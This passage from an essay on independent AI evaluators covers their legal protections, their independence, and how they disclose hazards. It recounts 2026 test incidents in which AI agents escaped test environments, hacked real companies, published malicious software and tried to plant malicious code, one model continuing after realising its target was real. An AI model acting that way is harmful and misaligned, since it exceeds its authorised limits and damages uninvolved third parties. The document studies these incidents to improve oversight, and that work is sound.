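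Scott Singer and colleagues note that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). Such frameworks put the main duties on developers. An evaluator can argue inside the company that the law requires the developer to report something, but the developer still makes the decision.

### Europe's different approach

The European Union's AI Act also places the reporting duty on developers. Those whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk" must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

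EU law gives more protection to an evaluator who wants to speak. The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, including contractors and their staff as well as employees. They are not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if they have reasonable grounds to think the disclosure is necessary to reveal a breach. But this protection depends on a breach, so it is much weaker when an evaluator finds a serious hazard in a model and the developer is obeying the law.

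A voluntary code of practice accompanies the Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators for publishing findings, provided that the evaluators act responsibly and follow the company's disclosure policy. The policy may not block publication for more than 30 business days unless publishing would materially increase the risk, so a developer cannot extend the delay just because the findings are embarrassing. Six weeks is a reasonable time to repair a fault, but it is a very long wait if people are already in danger.

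### Who is protected for going to the authorities

American whistleblower laws mostly protect employees from their own employers. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing or silencing employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks when they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. The six METR staff at Anthropic have employee-level access but are not its employees, so the law probably does not protect them. General whistleblower laws in New York and Illinois have a similar gap because they cover an employer's own practices, and evaluators work for METR or Apollo, not for the company that owns the dangerous model.

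A federal trade secrets law is more useful. It gives immunity to any individual who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official solely to report a suspected violation of law. A METR researcher who believed that a developer had lied to California about a critical safety incident could probably use it, but one who had found a frightening but lawful model could not be sure of its protection.

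Even if individuals had complete immunity, a developer angry with METR could retaliate against the organisation without suing anyone. It could decline to renew the contract, and no American whistleblower law obviously forces it to invite METR back. The public letter's demand for protection from retaliation therefore concerns a problem that ordinary employment law does not cover.

Publication rights fill part of the gap. If METR may publish a finding without approval, sending the same text to a regulator is hardly disloyal. But these rights don't cover redacted material, and tier-one evaluators need permission to publish anything. Evaluators should settle in the contract whether they may give a government an unredacted report in confidence, because a developer will be much less willing to agree once the report contains a bad finding.

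### Who chooses the evaluators and what it does to them

METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments. In August 2026 it reported raising around $71 million in commitments over six months, so it is in a much stronger position than an auditor whose largest client is threatening to leave. But it does accept free model access and computing credits from developers. METR estimates that its investigation at OpenAI that summer used roughly $400,000 worth of the company's AI services.

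Outside evaluators depend on AI companies mainly for access. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who evaluates them, and a company can pick an evaluator it expects to be lenient without ever asking for leniency. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that their privileged access "comes at a cost".

Besides money and access, job prospects can tie evaluators to developers. The field is small, and many evaluators could earn more at a developer. By the time *Trust but Verify* appeared in November 2026, one of its writers had moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI. Nothing suggests that either softened the report, but someone who hopes to work at a company next year has a reason to soften criticism of it. OpenAI's protocols for its four assessors include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods.

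METR's record gives some reassurance. In May it said publicly that an Anthropic conclusion lacked adequate support, and in October Anthropic gave it the deepest access that any evaluator had there. METR then reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next risk report. The criticism clearly did not end the relationship. But Anthropic had just publicly promised independent evaluation, and excluding a well-known critic would have looked very bad, so a less well-known evaluator might not have fared as well.

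In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, went to OpenAI to investigate. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but it grew to six days over three trips after the investigators pointed out gaps in the data. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last trip. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that, apart from the exceptions it notes, OpenAI redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

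They also edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings, but Reuters reports that they admitted worrying that a harsh report might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this worry shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting.

This was a legitimate concern, since an evaluator that scares every developer away will investigate nothing. The same reasoning led UN officials to tone down their casualty figures in Sri Lanka. METR and Redwood behaved much better, because they published their conclusions and disclosed the pressure, but readers still cannot tell which sentences would have been stronger without it.

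Central funding and random assignment improved the accuracy of pollution auditors in Gujarat, and similar measures could reduce a developer's power over its evaluators. But very few organisations can assess an advanced AI model, so random assignment might give evaluators work outside their expertise, such as a chemist asked to study deception. A regulator could instead keep a list of competent evaluators for each subject and choose among them. The developer could still object to a particular evaluator for a stated reason, such as work for a competitor, but could no longer pick the one it found least demanding.

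## Handling a hazard found in an AI system

Even an evaluator that a regulator chose carefully could make a serious mistake. If the evaluator is testing how well a model can hack, the mistake may harm people who have never heard of the evaluator. This happened in 2026 to Irregular, a Tel Aviv start-up with about 45 employees. Frenkel's *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* describes a typical test, in which Irregular tells a model that it is in a safe environment, often cut off from the internet, and asks it to carry out a cyberattack. In some tests the internet connection was open, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google got online and broke into real companies' systems.

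### Seven weeks of disclosures

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the most complete set of dates. OpenAI (2026) says when it heard from Irregular, and The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* covers the last stage.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April and May | Models break into real systems during Irregular's tests. Anthropic's earliest incident dates from April, and Google's three from May. |
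| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models attacked Hugging Face during a different test. |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts searching the records of 141,006 test runs and stops its cyber tests the same day. |
| 24 July | Anthropic has identified three incidents, at three organisations. |
| 27 July | Anthropic tells Irregular and tries to tell the three organisations, but reaches only two. |
| 29 July | Irregular tells OpenAI. Google hears at about the same time. |
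| 30 July | Anthropic goes public. |
| 4 August | OpenAI goes public. |
| 5–6 August | Meta confirms that one of its models broke into an outside company's systems. |
| 7 August | News appears that Irregular will not say whether the fault affected other clients. |
| Later in August | Irregular publishes its own account. |
| 18 September | Google confirms its three breaches, after the Wall Street Journal reports them. |

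Anthropic seems to have found the fault first. It says that Irregular did not know about it either, and Irregular's statement that it acted "after working with one of our customers on the issue" is consistent with this. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Irregular told Google after discovering the attack on Hugging Face, and places that attack in Irregular's tests. Frenkel does the same, but OpenAI says the Hugging Face attack was separate.

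The date when the hacked companies found out is harder to establish. Anthropic gives a date and says that neither of the two organisations it reached had noticed the intrusion. Google says it made sure that all three companies affected in its case knew, but doesn't say when. In its post, OpenAI says only that affected third parties "were notified", without saying who told them. Meta gave few details at the time but promised a "full retrospective", according to *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

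### What Irregular said, and when

On 7 August, Martin reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (2026) that he had asked Irregular whether Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were the only clients affected. A spokesperson replied that the investigation was continuing and that the company could not give further details. Irregular has since said that it told the relevant developers in late July, so it already knew about Google when it gave that answer.

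Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published later that month, is more misleading. It says that Irregular waited for "public comments from all relevant customers" before publishing. A reader would conclude that every affected developer had come forward, but Google said nothing publicly until September. Elsewhere it says that the timing allowed "some of the relevant parties" to finish their disclosures, which is closer to the truth.

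Irregular and Anthropic also disagree about the number of scenarios. Irregular traces all the disclosures to one underlying issue in a single scenario, while Anthropic says its three incidents each happened in a different scenario. Both describe a scenario in which the invented target shared its name with a real website, so some models attacked the real website. Irregular's account concentrates on that scenario and does not discuss the incident in which, according to Anthropic, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems.

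In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, the computer scientist Alan Woodward objects that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". He is right, since each hacked company had to find out for itself what a model had taken, whatever the cause. He also points out that Irregular's postmortem has no dates and nothing outsiders could check. The article's complaint that Irregular did not say whether the hacked companies knew seems unfair, because Irregular wrote that it had made sure they did.

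The number of scenarios affects how people interpret the breaches. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that four developers losing control of four models would raise questions about what models can do, while one badly configured test raises questions about how suppliers are managed. The argument has considerable merit, but the models' behaviour mattered too. Anthropic says that one of its older models realised its target was real and carried on, whereas its newest model stopped.

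### When the monitor's own test does the damage

Irregular built the environment in which the models were running and left it connected to the internet, whereas the two officers who drove past the depot had not stacked the shells. Irregular therefore cannot claim to have been a bystander, and its duty to the hacked companies is mainly the negative duty not to harm them. It was also a party in control, because it could cut the connection. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Irregular did so for all the models it tests.

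A monitor in this position should stop the test at once and then tell the people it has harmed. They have a stronger claim than the client because they never agreed to take part in the test or keep it secret. The monitor can give them useful notice without revealing trade secrets by explaining when the intruder got in, what it copied and which passwords to change, and leaving out the model's name.

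Anthropic identified its three incidents on a Friday and contacted the organisations the following Monday. It may have needed the weekend to work out whom to call. But a company unaware of a break-in will not know to change its passwords, and someone else may be using them.

The monitor will be tempted to give too much weight to its own embarrassment. The rule for when to speak allows an ordinary monitor to consider the access it could lose by speaking, because other people benefit from that access. A tester that has caused a break-in may reasonably worry that useful testing will stop, but it should not weigh its own reputation against the safety of the people it has harmed.

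The worry about testing is serious. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models after the incidents, so honest reporting made outside scrutiny harder for a while. If developers drop every tester that admits a mistake, testers will learn to hide their mistakes. Anthropic handled blame sensibly. It listed what both sides could have done, such as checking the connection beforehand and watching the logs, and said it would make its own repairs as if it alone were responsible.

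The break-ins went unnoticed for so long because they were hard to spot, which is Irregular's best excuse. Irregular says they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, in logs full of attacks that the models were supposed to attempt. Anthropic found six affected runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. But the difficulty of spotting the break-ins does not explain why nobody checked whether the test machines could reach the internet. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security specialist, told Semafor that such checks are "basic control measures".

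A tester should not be the only one to investigate its own mistake. Anthropic said it was arranging for METR to review its incidents with access to all the transcripts. Irregular announced no comparable review in its August account.

### What a tester owes its other clients

Once Anthropic told Irregular about the fault, Irregular had information that its other clients urgently needed. OpenAI could not search its records for break-ins it had no reason to suspect. According to the dates Anthropic and OpenAI gave, Irregular took two days to tell OpenAI, which is reasonably quick.

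A monitor can tell one client about a fault found in another client's test without exposing the other client. Irregular could say that a certain version of its environment had been online between two dates, list the runs that used it, and explain how to check them for problems, without mentioning Anthropic.

A commentary in SC Media suggests that contracts require a tester to notify every client whose runs passed through a faulty environment, whoever discovered the fault. Clients could also ask the tester to check their past runs and report the result. The tester has to record which environment, network settings and safeguards each run used. Without these records, it may know about a fault but be unable to tell which clients were affected.

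The tester should also tell clients whose runs were clean that it checked and found them unaffected, so they don't have to search for the problem themselves. A tester with 30 clients that contacts only the four it is sure were affected is relying heavily on its own records to rule out the other 26.

The public had a weaker claim to the details but a strong claim to know roughly how often this had happened. Irregular may have promised its clients secrecy, and so few companies make models of this kind that even disclosing the number four would have pointed to Google. Irregular could have handled this by telling Google on 7 August that it would publish the number of clients and incidents at the end of the month, giving Google three weeks to make its own announcement.

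Google told the Guardian, the Irish Times' source, that public disclosure was unnecessary because its model had not damaged the three companies. Google did make the most urgent notifications, to the companies and, according to the Business Times, to the authorities. But outsiders have only Google's word that there was no damage, and even a break-in that stops early is evidence about what a model will do and how well its testers contain it.

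### The UK institute's disclosure

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar accident and reported it much more fully. *Incident Report* (2026) says AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems on 28 July, three days into a hacking test. According to OpenAI, the institute contained the activity within about an hour. AISI's report was public by 4 August.

*Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) quotes the institute's finding that agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet 19 times in 122 attempts. The agents targeted real people and organisations, without success as far as the institute knew. Two of the 19 actions involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest Anthropic's Mythos 5. Pinsent Masons reports that in the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a piece of open-source software.

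Unlike Irregular, the institute had left the internet connection on deliberately, to make the test more realistic. Part of its mistake was not instructing the agents on how they could and could not use the connection. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute is now restricting when agents can get online and adding monitoring to block them in real time.

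The Record notes that the institute named the models, counted the incidents, said when it detected them and promised an independent review. Readers could therefore compare its statements with the developers', which they could not easily do with Irregular's. In fairness to Irregular, the institute is a government body with no investors or paying clients to lose, and the attacks it had to disclose had failed.

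The institute was slower than Irregular to tell OpenAI, waiting until 3 August, six days after it noticed the problem. If OpenAI had been running the same model elsewhere with an open connection, a two-line message on the first evening could have helped.

### A standard report and a place to send it

Irregular knew who its clients were, but an independent researcher who finds a fault in one chatbot may not know which other products share it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by the AI researcher Shayne Longpre and 33 colleagues, proposed a system for passing such findings on. Longpre and Appel summarise the proposal in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*.

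The researcher would start by filling in a standard flaw report, with fields for the system she tested, the date, what went wrong, how to reproduce it and which of the developer's policies it violates. The date matters because developers change their models, sometimes overnight. If the flaw is in the model's answers, she should also say how often it occurs, since a model may answer the same question differently each time. Without a rate, the developer can't tell whether "It gave dangerous advice" means one bad answer in 10,000 or one in three.

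A researcher who reports a flaw also needs legal protection. Longpre and Appel want developers to promise not to take legal action against a researcher unless there is evidence that she broke their published rules for testing. Developers should let people report flaws anonymously and should stay in contact with them during the repair. Many developers offer only an email address. Developers that pay for reports often pay only for security flaws, so a researcher who shows that a model gives harmful medical advice may earn nothing.

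Finally, a Disclosure Coordination Center would receive each report and send it to everyone who might need to act, including developers whose models probably have the same flaw and companies that have built products on those models. Ordinary software already has a similar system called VINCE, which Carnegie Mellon University developed and a US government agency sponsors. It receives reports of security flaws from outsiders and coordinates the response (Faegre Drinker, 2026).

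The centre would be useful, but it would also collect descriptions of unrepaired flaws in one place, which would make it a target for thieves. It would also have no obvious power to make a developer act. Unless its rules set out what it must do when a developer ignores a report, reports could arrive and lead to no action, as happened at the headquarters in New York in 1994.

However, a centre that handled reports about 50 companies could publish how many companies a fault had affected without revealing which ones.

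### Embargoes

Publishing the details of a flaw can help people misuse it. If a certain wording makes a model ignore its safeguards, a researcher who publishes that wording gives it to every reader. Since flaws often transfer between models, it may also work on products whose developers have not heard of it. The shells at the depot are different, because a newspaper story about the stove would not make an explosion easier to cause in other towns.

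An *embargo*, a fixed delay before publication, gives developers time to repair the flaw. Suppose a few criminals already use a flaw on one victim a day. Publication would raise the number of victims to ten a day until developers repaired the flaw.

| What the researcher does | Days until the repair | Victims before the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes at once, so the developer rushes | 10 | 100 |
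| Publishes after a 30-day embargo | 30 | 30 |
| Never publishes, so the developer takes its time | 200 | 200 |

With these invented figures, the embargo works because it has a fixed end date. A developer that expects publication on day 30 has much more reason to hurry than one that can postpone publication indefinitely. But if criminals were already using the flaw on eight victims a day, there would be 240 victims during a 30-day embargo, and it would be better to publish at once.

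A flaw in several products complicates this, because each additional developer told about it can make a repair but could also leak it. If each recipient independently has a 5 per cent chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 19 per cent with four recipients and 64 per cent with twenty. And if three developers finish on time and the fourth does not, publishing exposes the fourth's customers, while waiting rewards its delay. The researcher can then disclose that the flaw exists, name the products still unrepaired and withhold the wording for a short further period.

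An embargo should withhold details that would help misusers while allowing the release of advice that would help possible victims. Irregular more or less did the reverse in what it told the public. It described the cause of the break-ins in August but withheld the number of clients, which would have been of little use to a hacker, and gave no public date for releasing that number.

### How companies respond to outside findings

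A researcher who waits out an embargo trusts the developer to act on the finding in the meantime. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for public evidence that developers act on outsiders' findings. Stephen Casper and three colleagues reviewed 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026, containing 1,120 distinct findings. They classed 211 of these as adverse findings about identifiable models or developers that might pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks.

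Of the 211 adverse findings, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. In 154 of those cases, or 86 per cent, the researchers found no publicly documented company response that was specific and proportionate. A response counted only if the company described a particular measure, such as a change to the model or a new safeguard, and attributed it to the finding. Forty of the 211 findings were taken up in public policy, but only one case led to binding action.

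The real rate of response is probably higher than 14 per cent, because a developer that quietly repaired a model, or announced the repair without crediting the outsider, would count as not having responded. Companies have some reason to keep quiet about repairs, since describing a repair may reveal the flaw. Nobody outside the companies can say how much higher the real rate is.

An evaluator who reports a flaw to a developer and hears nothing cannot tell whether her report has failed, so she does not know whether to escalate. She should ask for a written answer by a set date and then repeat her test, which will show whether the flaw is still there even if the developer never replies.

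### Missing allergies, from finding to publication

Suppose a developer hires a small non-profit to test an AI assistant that summarises patients' records for clinics. On Monday morning an evaluator notices that a summary has left out a drug allergy. The patient's record contains a letter with an unusual phrase. She makes up 200 records of patients with allergies and runs each with and without the phrase. The assistant leaves out the allergy for 46 of the records with the phrase and none of those without it. She then uses an ordinary account to run the records with the phrase through a rival's assistant, which leaves out the allergy for 18 of them.

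The phrase sometimes turns up in real letters by chance, and anyone who knew about it could add it to a record on purpose. Suppose clinics use the first assistant on 12,000 records a day, one patient in ten has a drug allergy, and one record in a thousand contains the phrase. Then 1.2 records a day have both, and the summary omits the allergy in 23 per cent of those, or about one dangerous summary every four days. Doctors will catch some of them, but the evaluator should not wait a month before telling anyone.

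| Deadline | What the evaluator does | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 5 p.m. | Saves her results and asks a colleague to repeat the test from scratch | She reports anyway, and says that nobody has repeated it |
| Tuesday, noon | Sends each developer a flaw report on its own product. She asks for a reply within 24 hours and a warning to clinics by Friday noon | If a developer has not replied by Wednesday noon, she writes to its chief executive and board |
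| Friday, noon | Checks whether each developer has warned its clinics | She gives the health regulator the full report in confidence |
| Friday, 5 p.m. | Asks medical associations to pass on a general warning, if either developer has not warned its clinics | Her non-profit publishes the warning itself |
| Two days after a repair | Runs all her records again | She tells the developer, and the regulator if it already has the report |
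| Day 30 | Publishes her method, including the phrase | She may extend the embargo once, by 14 days, if a repair is nearly ready and the clinics know about the flaw |

On Tuesday afternoon the first developer asks her to tell no one for two weeks while it works on a repair. She can agree to keep the phrase secret for that long, but she should not agree to delay the warning to clinics, because doctors can protect patients today by checking the original record. Only the developer has the list of clinics, so it is best placed to warn them, and it emails them all on Thursday.

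The rival does not answer. She writes to its board on Wednesday, reports it to the regulator at noon on Friday, and contacts the medical associations at five that day. Her general warning reads, "Some AI assistants leave drug allergies out of their summaries. Check the original record before you prescribe." It names no product and would not help anyone tamper with a record.

Her contract forbids her to publish anything without the first developer's approval. The general warning may technically break it, since she learned about the flaw while working for that developer. She could ask for approval on Thursday, and the developer will find it awkward to refuse after just warning its own clinics. If it does refuse, she is in a similar position to the depot inspector who promised secrecy, and she can give the warning while withholding everything the developer has a legitimate interest in keeping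 confidential. A better contract would have allowed warnings about risks to life.

She has tested only two of what may be ten assistants. Because the coordination centre does not exist, she has to write to the other eight developers herself instead of sending it one report, and some may suspect her of looking for work.

### What carries over from peacekeeping

Much of what peacekeepers learned applies to this evaluator. She must report the flaw even though she cannot repair the assistant, just as limits on boarding ships did not excuse UNIFIL from reporting a cargo. She considers whether the flaw is real separately from whether publishing it is wise, a distinction that UN officials in Sri Lanka did not make. She also takes a further step when a deadline passes, whereas none followed when President Habyarimana let 48 hours pass in 1994.

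Dallaire's superiors answered to the Security Council, though they did not inform it. No comparable body oversees AI developers, and the Council's record is a reason not to expect too much of one. The nearest substitutes are national regulators, legislatures and, in Europe, the AI Office, each of which can deal with only some developers and some hazards. In August the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter to Meta that questioned its safeguards after the breach. Google had made no such disclosure for senators to ask about. An evaluator therefore has to decide before the test who will receive an unresolved finding, and get the developer to agree.

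The people at risk from an AI system are often harder to identify. The inspector could walk through the market and talk to forty stallholders. When a model breaks into a company's systems, the logs may show which company, though Anthropic still had trouble reaching one of the three companies in its case. Nobody has a list of the patients whose letters contain a strange phrase, and if a model could help someone make a weapon, the possible victims include almost everyone. The evaluator has to warn intermediaries, such as clinics or the site that distributed the malicious software. If there are none, a warning may not give people anything they can act on, and she should concentrate on reporting and escalation.

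Peacekeepers also tend to deal with one party in control at a time. The army can move the shells in its depot without leaving a neighboring army anything to fix, so reporting the hazard to that army is enough. A flaw in an AI model may be present in the products of several competitors, each of which would like to know about the others' problems while keeping its own private. Reporting the flaw to only one of them leaves the others' customers exposed.

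In some ways the evaluator has an easier job. She is unlikely to be shot at, so she has less excuse for silence than an unarmed observer. If a developer doubts her finding, it can run the test itself the same afternoon, whereas the inspector had to wait until Friday to see whether the baker was right. Staying quiet to keep access is also harder to justify when the product is on sale, because she can keep testing it through an ordinary account.

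A repair to an AI system may come too late to remove the hazard. An army can remove the danger from shells stored beside a market by moving them, but a developer that has let people download a model can correct only the version on its own website, not the copies on other people's computers. No single party controls those copies, so the monitor cannot report the hazard to anyone who could correct them all.
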